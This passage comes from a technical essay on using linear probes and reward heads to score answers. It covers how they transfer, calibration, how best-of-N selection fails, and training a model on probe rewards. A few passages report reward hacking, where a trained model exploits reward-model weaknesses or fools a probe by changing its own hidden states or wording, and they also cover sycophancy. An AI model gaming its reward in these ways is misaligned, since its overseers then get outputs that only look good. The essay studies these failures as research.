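The second term penalises changes that would make the hidden states useless for writing text. ANCHOR tests the same idea more directly by penalising drift, and its average gain of 0.9 points suggests that drift is a small part of the problem.

Distortion also doesn't fit the errors behind the largest gap in GENIES, on the length shift. A head that no longer fits the target's features should make scattered mistakes, which would push accuracy towards 50%. Instead, LoRA consistently preferred the short answer, which looks like a rule it learned from the source.

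Prompt-tuning leaves all of a model's weights frozen. Clymer and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that this should make it less likely than full fine-tuning to damage the model's representations, but prompt-tuning transferred no better than LoRA in GENIES.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* reports a more direct test. It fitted probes for true and false answers on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, then applied the same directions, without refitting, to the hidden states of a fully fine-tuned copy. On the eight held-out datasets, the logistic-regression probe rose from 69.2% to 75.2% and the mass-mean probe from 70.5% to 74.5%. Both should have fallen if tuning had scrambled the features.

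This shows that fine-tuning can sharpen a general feature instead of damaging it. It doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues, because the tuning data came from 41 datasets, and they argue that tuning does little harm when the source data covers most of the directions that matter in the target. A better test would be to tune on one dataset and then apply the direction found before tuning, which is closer to the case of training on a few hundred cooking pairs.

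### Too few parameters to fit the quirks

A probe can fit the peculiarities of the source data even though it has far fewer weights than a fine-tuned model. Even a linear probe can fit random labels when it has more weights than training examples, and the one in GENIES has 6,144 weights (128 for each attention head) and only about 650 training pairs.

The way a mass-mean probe is computed limits overfitting more than its number of weights does. Its weights are never adjusted to correct the pairs it gets wrong, so it can't memorise an odd example, though it still picks up response length as a cue.

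Prompt-tuning counts against this explanation too, since it trains few parameters and still transferred poorly. Alderete and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate on familiar prompts, which also counts against the explanation but is only weak evidence about transfer.

There is some evidence that probes can also transfer poorly. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) moved probes on Qwen3-1.7B from one set of mathematics problems to another. Probes that only separated good answers from bad ones had F1 scores of about 35 to 62%, similar to their scores on familiar data. Probes that predicted a grade from 1 to 5 fell to about 10 to 25%. The paper sensibly recommends controlling the capacity of probes when reporting transfer. However, the drop needn't come from the five-way probes' extra parameters, because a five-way grade is harder to predict than a two-way verdict,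 and graders may use the scale differently on different datasets.

Low capacity is not enough to make a readout safe on new data, because stronger regularisation can make it less safe. Cheng and Lippl (2026) found a case of this in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. They trained language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on rankings, such as which of two sports teams would win. The main version has nine items. The model is trained only on neighbouring pairs (item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on) and one exception to the ranking, in which item 6 beats item 4. It is then tested on pairs it hasn't seen.

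The hardest of these is item 3 against item 7, on either side of the exception. When Cheng and Lippl retrained only the linear readout and increased the penalty on changing it, accuracy on this pair fell below 50%. According to their theory, the readout in effect gives every item a rank and adds a separate correction for each pair it has trained on. Large ranks incur a large penalty, so the readout moves the items before the exception down and the items after it up, until item 3 ranks below item 7.

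This kind of error occurs only in a model that represents the two items jointly, as a judge does when it sees both answers in one prompt. A reward model that scores each answer separately represents only their ranks, and in the theory a purely rank-based model never makes this error. The result is therefore a concern for pairwise probes more than for reward heads.

Cheng and Lippl also compared the linear readout with LoRA and full fine-tuning on rankings without an exception. The readout and full fine-tuning generally did better than LoRA. Neither capacity nor distortion alone explains this, since capacity would have put LoRA between the other two and distortion would have kept full fine-tuning from matching the readout. The rankings were invented and weren't preferences between answers, but the results show that no simple rule about the number of trained weights holds everywhere.

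### A direction the model already has

The most hopeful explanation is that the model learned what a good answer is during pretraining, and represents it as a direction in its activations that a few hundred labels are enough to find. This would explain why, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, the activation-reading methods that are trained on labels rank in nearly the same order on familiar data as under a distribution shift.

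Two results weaken the case for a shared direction. CCS, which uses no labels, barely beats chance on familiar pairs but transfers as well on average as LAT with the instruction-following prompt. On the sycophancy shift, contrastive arithmetic falls well below chance while Mass Mean Shift and LAT with the plain prompt score well above it, which shouldn't happen if they all read the same direction. The general pattern also has a more ordinary explanation, since a noisy estimate of any direction would do worse on both familiar and new data.

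*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) provides better support. It fine-tuned models on new relations, each made by a random one-to-one relabelling of a relation the model knew from pretraining. In all 11 models, the new relations generalised better when a linear probe could read the answers to the original relation before tuning. When a tuned model got a new item wrong, its answer tended to match the one the probe would have given.

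Linear structure from pretraining therefore does matter for transfer. But fine-tuning and probing both seem to build on that structure, so this result does more to explain why either method transfers at all than why a probe would transfer better.

### Truth as a test case

Researchers have looked hardest for a shared direction for truth, which is a simpler concept than answer quality. If the concept-direction explanation fails for truth, it is unlikely to hold for judging proofs.

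The first results in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* were discouraging. A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA beat full fine-tuning on that dataset's test questions, 82.3% to 79.5%, but did slightly worse on new datasets. GENIES shows the opposite pattern, with the probe behind on familiar data and ahead on new data. But in the TruthfulQA study, fine-tuning did worse than the probes when both were trained on just one of the study's other tasks. Training on a narrow source evidently doesn't favour either method reliably.

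In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) compared the directions that probes learn on different tasks. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and fitted a logistic-regression probe on each dataset to predict whether the answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When they forced the probes to use as few of the 3,584 numbers in the model's activation vector as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. The probes transferred mainly between datasets of similar factual questions.

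Calling these directions orthogonal is a stretch. Two random directions in a space of that size have a cosine of about 0.02 in either direction, so a cosine of 0.3 is a strong relation. The ordinary cosine can also mislead because it treats every direction in the space as equally important. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

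similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Suppose w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and that the first coordinate of the test data has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because both probes give the same weight to the coordinate that varies most.

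The weighted similarity predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe fitted on the target data separates it almost perfectly, any other probe with highly correlated scores will also do well. Calculating the similarity requires a probe fitted on target labels, so the cooking developer couldn't use it to predict success on the proofs.

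### Whether many datasets reveal one direction

Supporters of a general truth direction reply that one dataset is too little to find it, and the probes in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* transferred far better after training on 41 datasets. Azizian and colleagues also trained on several datasets but reached the opposite conclusion. Their probes lost a lot of accuracy on each dataset even after training on the other six, and no weighted combination of the other six directions did as well as a probe trained on the target dataset.

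The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because both studies found partial transfer and compared it with different baselines. Azizian and colleagues used six datasets and predicted whether the model's own answer was right, which depends partly on how hard the question is. The larger study used 41 datasets with ready-made true and false answers. Its logistic-regression probe also did worse on new tasks, reaching 69.2%, compared with 79.1% when the training data included the test datasets.

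*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model has some directions that work for many kinds of truth and others that work for only one. Probes transferred well among five kinds, including definitions, logic and ethics. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to please the user, and on statements made after a prompt to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all these domains did well on each of them.

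That last result shows that a direction covering all the domains exists, but not that the model has a general idea of truth. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a probe can add up several unrelated directions, one for each domain, and do well on every domain it was trained on. In a similar result from Azizian and colleagues, summing the probes for individual tasks worked about as well as training one probe on all of them. The spectrum hypothesis paper suggests a similar reading, and reports five mutually perpendicular directions that each separate true from false across domains.

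For the cooking developer, the important distinction is whether a domain was in the training data. A sum of separate directions would work on cooking, history and every other subject with labels, but could still fail on proofs.

GENIES used a base model, so its probe's success on sycophancy may be harder to repeat on an instruction-tuned model. Probes trained on other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

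### What pushing on a direction can show

A probe may detect something that only correlates with quality, so researchers also test whether the probe's direction affects the model's behavior. The best-known support for a truth direction comes from Marks and Tegmark, who made models treat false statements as true by adding a mass-mean direction to their activations.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations along several truth directions and measured the effect on 1,024 factual questions, using the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which means the ratio rose by about 5%. The general direction, which is best at detecting falsehood across domains, lowered the logarithm by 0.07. The effects are small, but the model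 doesn't seem to use the general direction to choose factual answers.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions what such tests can establish. The hypothesis holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. It usually comes with the claims that a larger step along a direction means more of the concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts. In November 2026, Hewitt published counterexamples to both claims. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

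Hewitt used optimisation to find these vectors, so they may be unusual ones that a mean difference would never produce. He anticipates this objection and replies that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that nobody has defined which vectors count as natural. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that ordinary probe directions behave as strangely as his. He also accepts that linear probes work well. His results cast more doubt on the causal tests than on the probes, because a vector can change a model's behaviour in a specific way without representing the concept a researcher has in mind.

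### The reward head as a direction

A trained reward head is also a direction, so researchers can compare it with directions that represent particular concepts. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, made this comparison for two open models with 8 billion parameters. He estimated directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and measured the cosine between each one and the reward head's weight vector. On Skywork-Reward, the cosines were 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity, 0.29 for both helpfulness and formality, 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging.

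The six cosines are close together, and this reward head aligns about equally with confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. All six directions probably share a component that has little to do with the named concepts, so the cosines are weak evidence that the head has learned to reward agreement and length more than helpfulness. In a separate check with only two or three pairs per cue, the same model gave lower scores to longer and more sycophantic answers. On the other model, ArmoRM, no cosine exceeded 0.08.

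Nadaf also added each concept direction to Skywork's activations and found that the reward rose in a straight line, which he takes as a strong sign that the concept is linear. But the slopes are all between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosines, as expected if he added the vectors just before the head. Adding a vector there always changes the score by its dot product with the head, so the straight line is little evidence beyond the cosine.

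Nadaf reports a clearer negative result. The score is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so he could easily calculate which ones contribute most along the head's direction. He compared this ranking with the effect of swapping each component's output between the better and the worse answer. The average rank correlation was −0.26 on Skywork and −0.03 on ArmoRM, though each average covers only three pairs of answers. In one Skywork pair, the last three MLPs contributed the most, but swapping the first MLP had by far the largest effect. A direction that fits the score well therefore doesn't show how the model arrived at the score, and the same caution applies to a probe's direction.

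### An experiment that would separate the explanations

GENIES doesn't show why a probe can transfer better than a trained reward head, because the two differ in several ways at once. They are fitted differently, they read from different parts of the model, and only the reward head's training changes the model. Where a probe reads can matter by itself. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, probes on attention heads beat probes on whole hidden states by at least 3 points on new tasks.

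A better experiment would keep everything the same except the one thing in question. The developer could train four scorers on the same cooking pairs, all with the Bradley–Terry loss and all reading the last token at the last layer:

- a linear head on the frozen model, which is a probe
- a small neural network on the same frozen hidden states
- a fine-tuned model that starts from a random head
- a fine-tuned model that starts from the probe's head

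The neural network is the most useful addition because it has far more capacity than the probe but can't change the hidden states. The targets would be textbook proofs with trusted labels, in three versions: one where the better proof tends to be longer (as in the cooking data), one where length is balanced, and one where the better proof tends to be shorter.

| Result on the proofs | Explanation it supports |
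|---|---|
| The probe gains on the reversed version about what it loses on the version that matches the source | Weak cue |
| The neural network does as well as the probe, and starting from the probe's head rescues fine-tuning | Distortion |
| The neural network does as badly as fine-tuning from a random head | Low capacity |
| The probe stays well above chance on all three versions and agrees with a probe fitted on another subject | Concept direction |

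In the last comparison, the two probes could agree simply because both follow length. To rule this out, the developer should fit the second probe on a subject with no length cue, such as history answers of matched length, and measure the correlation between the two probes' score differences on proofs of equal length. All four scorers should also reach similar accuracy on held-out cooking pairs. Otherwise, the scorer that learned the source best could appear to transfer worst only because it started from a higher accuracy. With five training runs per scorer, the developer could distinguish these patterns from the chance effects of a single random head.

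## Using the signal to rank answers or train a model

The GENIES tests measure which of two answers a reward model prefers. In practice, people use a reward model to pick one answer out of many, or to train a language model to write answers that score highly. Both uses favour the answers with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high only because the reward model made a mistake. Clymer and colleagues therefore warn that a reward model used for training has to generalise well in the worst case, not just on average. Otherwise the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

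### Calibration

The calibration errors in the earlier GENIES table are root-mean-square (RMS) errors over the five probability bins:

error = √[(1/5) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − aᵢ)²].

Here pᵢ is the average probability in bin i and aᵢ is the share of choices in that bin that are right. Every bin counts equally, so a method that is off by 0.05 in four bins and by 0.60 in the fifth has an error of 0.27, even if the fifth bin holds only a handful of pairs.

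Random guessing has the lowest calibration error, 0.01 compared with 0.30 for Mass Mean Shift and 0.37 for LoRA, because it gives every choice a probability of about 50% and is right about half the time. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is useful.

Calibration matters when a decision depends on the probability itself, for example if the cooking developer sends every proof pair with a probability below 90% to a mathematician. It doesn't matter when the developer picks the answer with the highest score, because applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change their order. But reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, so rescaling them can change what the model learns.

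### When a rare error takes over

Best-of-N selection samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 30% of a language model's proofs are sound. Another 69% have ordinary flaws, and the reward model always scores them below the sound ones. In the remaining 1%, a confident phrase hides a missing step, and the reward model scores these proofs above all the others. The reward model still ranks the sound proof higher in 69 out of 70 pairs of sound and flawed proofs, an accuracy of 98.6%.

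Best-of-N returns a sound proof if the samples include at least one sound proof and none of the overrated ones:

P(sound) = 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ.

The first term is the chance of drawing no overrated proof. The second removes the cases where every proof has an ordinary flaw.

| N | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sound proof | 30% | 73% | 88% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

Past ten samples, spending more compute makes the result worse. At 256 samples, the developer would do better to pick a proof at random.

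Accuracy on pairs determines the success rate of best-of-N only at N = 2. If p is the share of correct answers and A is the accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, best-of-2 succeeds with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)A, which is higher than p whenever A is above 50%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that for large N, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers produce the highest scores.

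They work out the case where the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If incorrect answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, their highest score catches up with that of the correct answers at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

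Suppose the means are 1 apart and σ_c is 1.

| σ_w | Accuracy on pairs | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 73% | 260 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |

A 3-point difference in pair accuracy separates a harmless weakness from one that appears within ten samples. The formula gives only a rough scale for the best N.

Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. That assumption fails if a cue such as length has reversed its relationship with correctness, since the reward model may then give the flawed proofs the higher average score.

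Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze the problem by rank in *Whether or Where?*. When a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N = 64 answers, about half of its picks come from the top 1% of scores. An error confined to the top fraction δ of answers is very hard to detect until N reaches about 1/δ, so a test with 8 samples can't show that a reward model is safe to use with 256.

The researchers also checked how often this happens, using public pools of 32 answers per prompt and 65 combinations of task and reward model. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy with one reward model declined only when the researchers hid the question from it. It then peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 points by N = 256.

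Earlier results were less encouraging. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance rises and then falls as N grows, and notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Gui and colleagues propose setting a limit on N by measuring how good the top-ranked answers really are on one set of labelled data. This measure and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where a limit would help, so average accuracy is still useful. The cooking developer could run this check on the textbook exercises, but not on the unlabelled proofs.

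### Ranking solutions by the generator's hidden states

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, train a small reward model on the hidden states that a language model has already computed while writing its solutions. They sample 64 solutions to each training problem from a frozen Qwen3 model and label each by whether its final answer is correct. The reward model, which has 2 to 3.4 million parameters, takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, passes the sequence through a two-layer transformer and outputs a score. They train it with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

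In best-of-8 selection with four sizes of Qwen3 on four mathematics benchmarks, HSRM matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it nearly matched a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained for mathematics. The larger verifier did better on the harder benchmarks, especially the AIME competition problems.

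The hidden states seem to matter more than the network that processes them. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, HSRM scored 86.3%, compared with 82.2% for a small text-only version. HSRM still scored 86.1% when given only the final hidden state. Li and Zhu don't test a linear probe on that state, but this result suggests one might do well.

HSRM's lead over signals that need much less compute is narrow. Li and Zhu compared it with simple scores such as total log probability, entropy and length. They chose the best simple score for each combination after seeing the results, which favors the simple scores. HSRM still won 12 of the 16 comparisons, tied two and lost two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. The true lead could be smaller, because HSRM's four GSM8K scores in this comparison match the best-of-64 scores in another of the paper's tables, which are up to 1.2 points above the best-of-8 scores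 there.

For the cooking developer, the most relevant test trains HSRM on GSM8K or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and applies it to the harder OlympiadBench without retraining. HSRM beat the 55-million-parameter verifier at every model size and stayed close to the 7-billion-parameter one. The problems get harder, but they are still mathematics and the solutions come from the same generator, so this is a much smaller shift than from cooking to proofs.

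All the methods often picked a wrong solution when a correct one was available. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 87.1% of problems, but HSRM picked a correct one for only 56.8%. In the Qwen3 tests, sampling 64 solutions instead of 8 raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points and never lowered it. This agrees with Gui and colleagues' finding that declines are rare at these sizes.

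### Training a model on a probe's score

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the reward in reinforcement learning. They wanted Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to state fewer falsehoods in long factual answers. Checking such answers normally takes a strong model with web search, which is expensive when training requires millions of checks.

The method works as follows:

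1. Gemma answers about 20,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts roughly 65 claims from each answer and checks them by web search.
2. One probe learns to find the claims in an answer, and a second learns to estimate the chance that each claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides whether to keep, correct or retract it, and writes a short continuation that does so.
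4. Gemini grades examples of these continuations. Two more probes learn to predict the grades, one for corrections and one for retractions.
5. During reinforcement learning, these last two probes supply the reward. The original Gemma also checks that each continuation is readable and specific.

The probes are nonlinear. The three that judge claims and continuations each learn which tokens to weight most heavily, then read a weighted combination of the tokens' hidden states. The one that finds claims is a small transformer. The correction probe alone was trained on 489,260 labelled examples, far more data than a few hundred cooking pairs.

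The full system, which used best-of-32 selection among the continuations, reduced false claims by 58%. The trained model made 10% fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 percentage points came from the model making fewer new mistakes after corrections were inserted into its answer as it wrote. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves, minus the harm from changing true claims.

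Much of this gain doesn't require the reward. The untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% when the same probes flagged claims and its own corrections were inserted. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections and retractions raised the reduction to 39.4%. Reinforcement learning and best-of-32 selection account for the rest.

The probes also selected better continuations than Gemma did when grading its own text. With one continuation per flagged falsehood, the untrained model properly corrected or retracted 17% of them. Choosing among 256 continuations raised this to 34% with the probes but only 22% with Gemma's written scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the model more prone to false claims.

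Training also made the model more likely to change true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The untrained model kept these claims 29 to 44% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. The reward rules give no reward for keeping a claim, so the model probably learned to change whatever the probes flagged. The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. In about 3% of answers, the inserted text disrupted the text after it. In one answer, the model wrongly retracted its claim that a real court case existed, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

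The trained model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vague, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic mistakes could affect both. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand to limit this risk. The test questions also come from the same collection as the training questions, so the 58% figure isn't evidence of transfer to a new kind of task.

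Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064, compared with about $3,818 for the probes, a 90-fold saving. This estimate excludes the cost of the labels used to train the two reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 continuations to produce those labels, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price per search. Including this cost reduces the saving on one training run to about 13-fold, although later runs can reuse the labels.

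During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text written by the model being trained (the student), and the probes read the frozen copy's hidden states. If they read the student's own hidden states, the student could raise its reward by changing those states without writing better corrections. With a frozen copy, only a change in the text can change the score. Training a model against a probe can still make the probe less reliable, because the student could find wording that fools it. After training, selection worked equally well with hidden states from either model, so there was no sign that the probes had become less reliable, though the researchers caution that this might happen with longer training.

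### Subtracting a probe's score

A probe can also correct an existing reward model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to detect sycophancy, and subtracted its score S from the original reward R:

new reward = R − λS.

They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across sampled answers to the same prompt. The original reward therefore still had more influence.

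If R and S are both linear readouts of the same hidden state h, with weights w and v, the new reward is (w − λv)·h, which is also a linear readout. In the earlier length example, w was (2, 2) and the length direction v was (0, 1). A λ of 2 gives weights of (2, 0), which removes the length cue, but a λ of 3 gives (2, −1), which penalises long answers even when they are good.

The researchers tested the method by asking a language model for feedback on 300 poems. In some prompts the user claimed to like the poem, and in others to dislike it. For each kind of prompt, they counted how often the feedback was more positive than the feedback from a neutral prompt. They measured sycophancy by how much higher this rate was when the user claimed to like the poem. When they used the original reward model to choose the best of N responses, sycophancy rose as N increased to 32, but it fell when they used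 the penalised reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the feedback remained equally useful, and the researchers leave the trade-off between sycophancy and performance to later work.

### Cost and access

The methods differ most in what they require of the model. In the table, a "pass" means running the answer through the language model once.

| Method | Access needed | What trains | Work to score one answer |
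|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a verdict | Text output | Nothing | One pass, plus any written reasoning |
| Likelihood scoring | Probability of each token in a given answer | Nothing | One pass |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | One direction | A dot product if the states are saved, otherwise one pass |
| LoRA reward model | Weights | About 1% of the weights, plus the head | One pass through the tuned model |
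| Full fine-tuning | Weights | All the weights, plus the head | One pass through a separate full copy |

On Llama-3.2-1B, a pass over a 300-token answer takes roughly 700 billion arithmetic operations, while the probe's dot product with 2,048 numbers takes about 4,000. At two bytes per number, the probe's direction takes up 4 kilobytes, a rank-16 adapter about 22 megabytes, and a full copy of the model about 2.5 gigabytes. HSRM has 4 to 7 megabytes of weights, compared with 15 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter verifier, and Li and Zhu estimate that it needs about five orders of magnitude less computation per solution than the verifier.

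A probe saves a full pass only if the probed model wrote the answers, since its hidden states are then already available. A tuned reward model can't reuse those states because tuning changed its weights. If another model or a person wrote the answers, the probe needs a full pass too, and scoring takes about as much compute as with LoRA. Training against a frozen copy, as in *Features as Rewards*, also requires that extra pass.

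Ranking many answers by comparing pairs can take a lot of judgments. Comparing every pair among 64 answers in both orders takes 4,032 judgments, while scoring each answer separately takes 64. A knockout tournament with each pair judged in both orders takes 126, but one mistake can eliminate the best answer.

If a closed model returns only text, developers can use only one of these methods on it, which is to ask it for a verdict. They can still have the closed model write the proofs and an open model score them, since a probe or reward head doesn't have to sit on the model that wrote the answer. But what the open model can detect in a proof then limits the signal, and each proof requires an extra pass through the open model.
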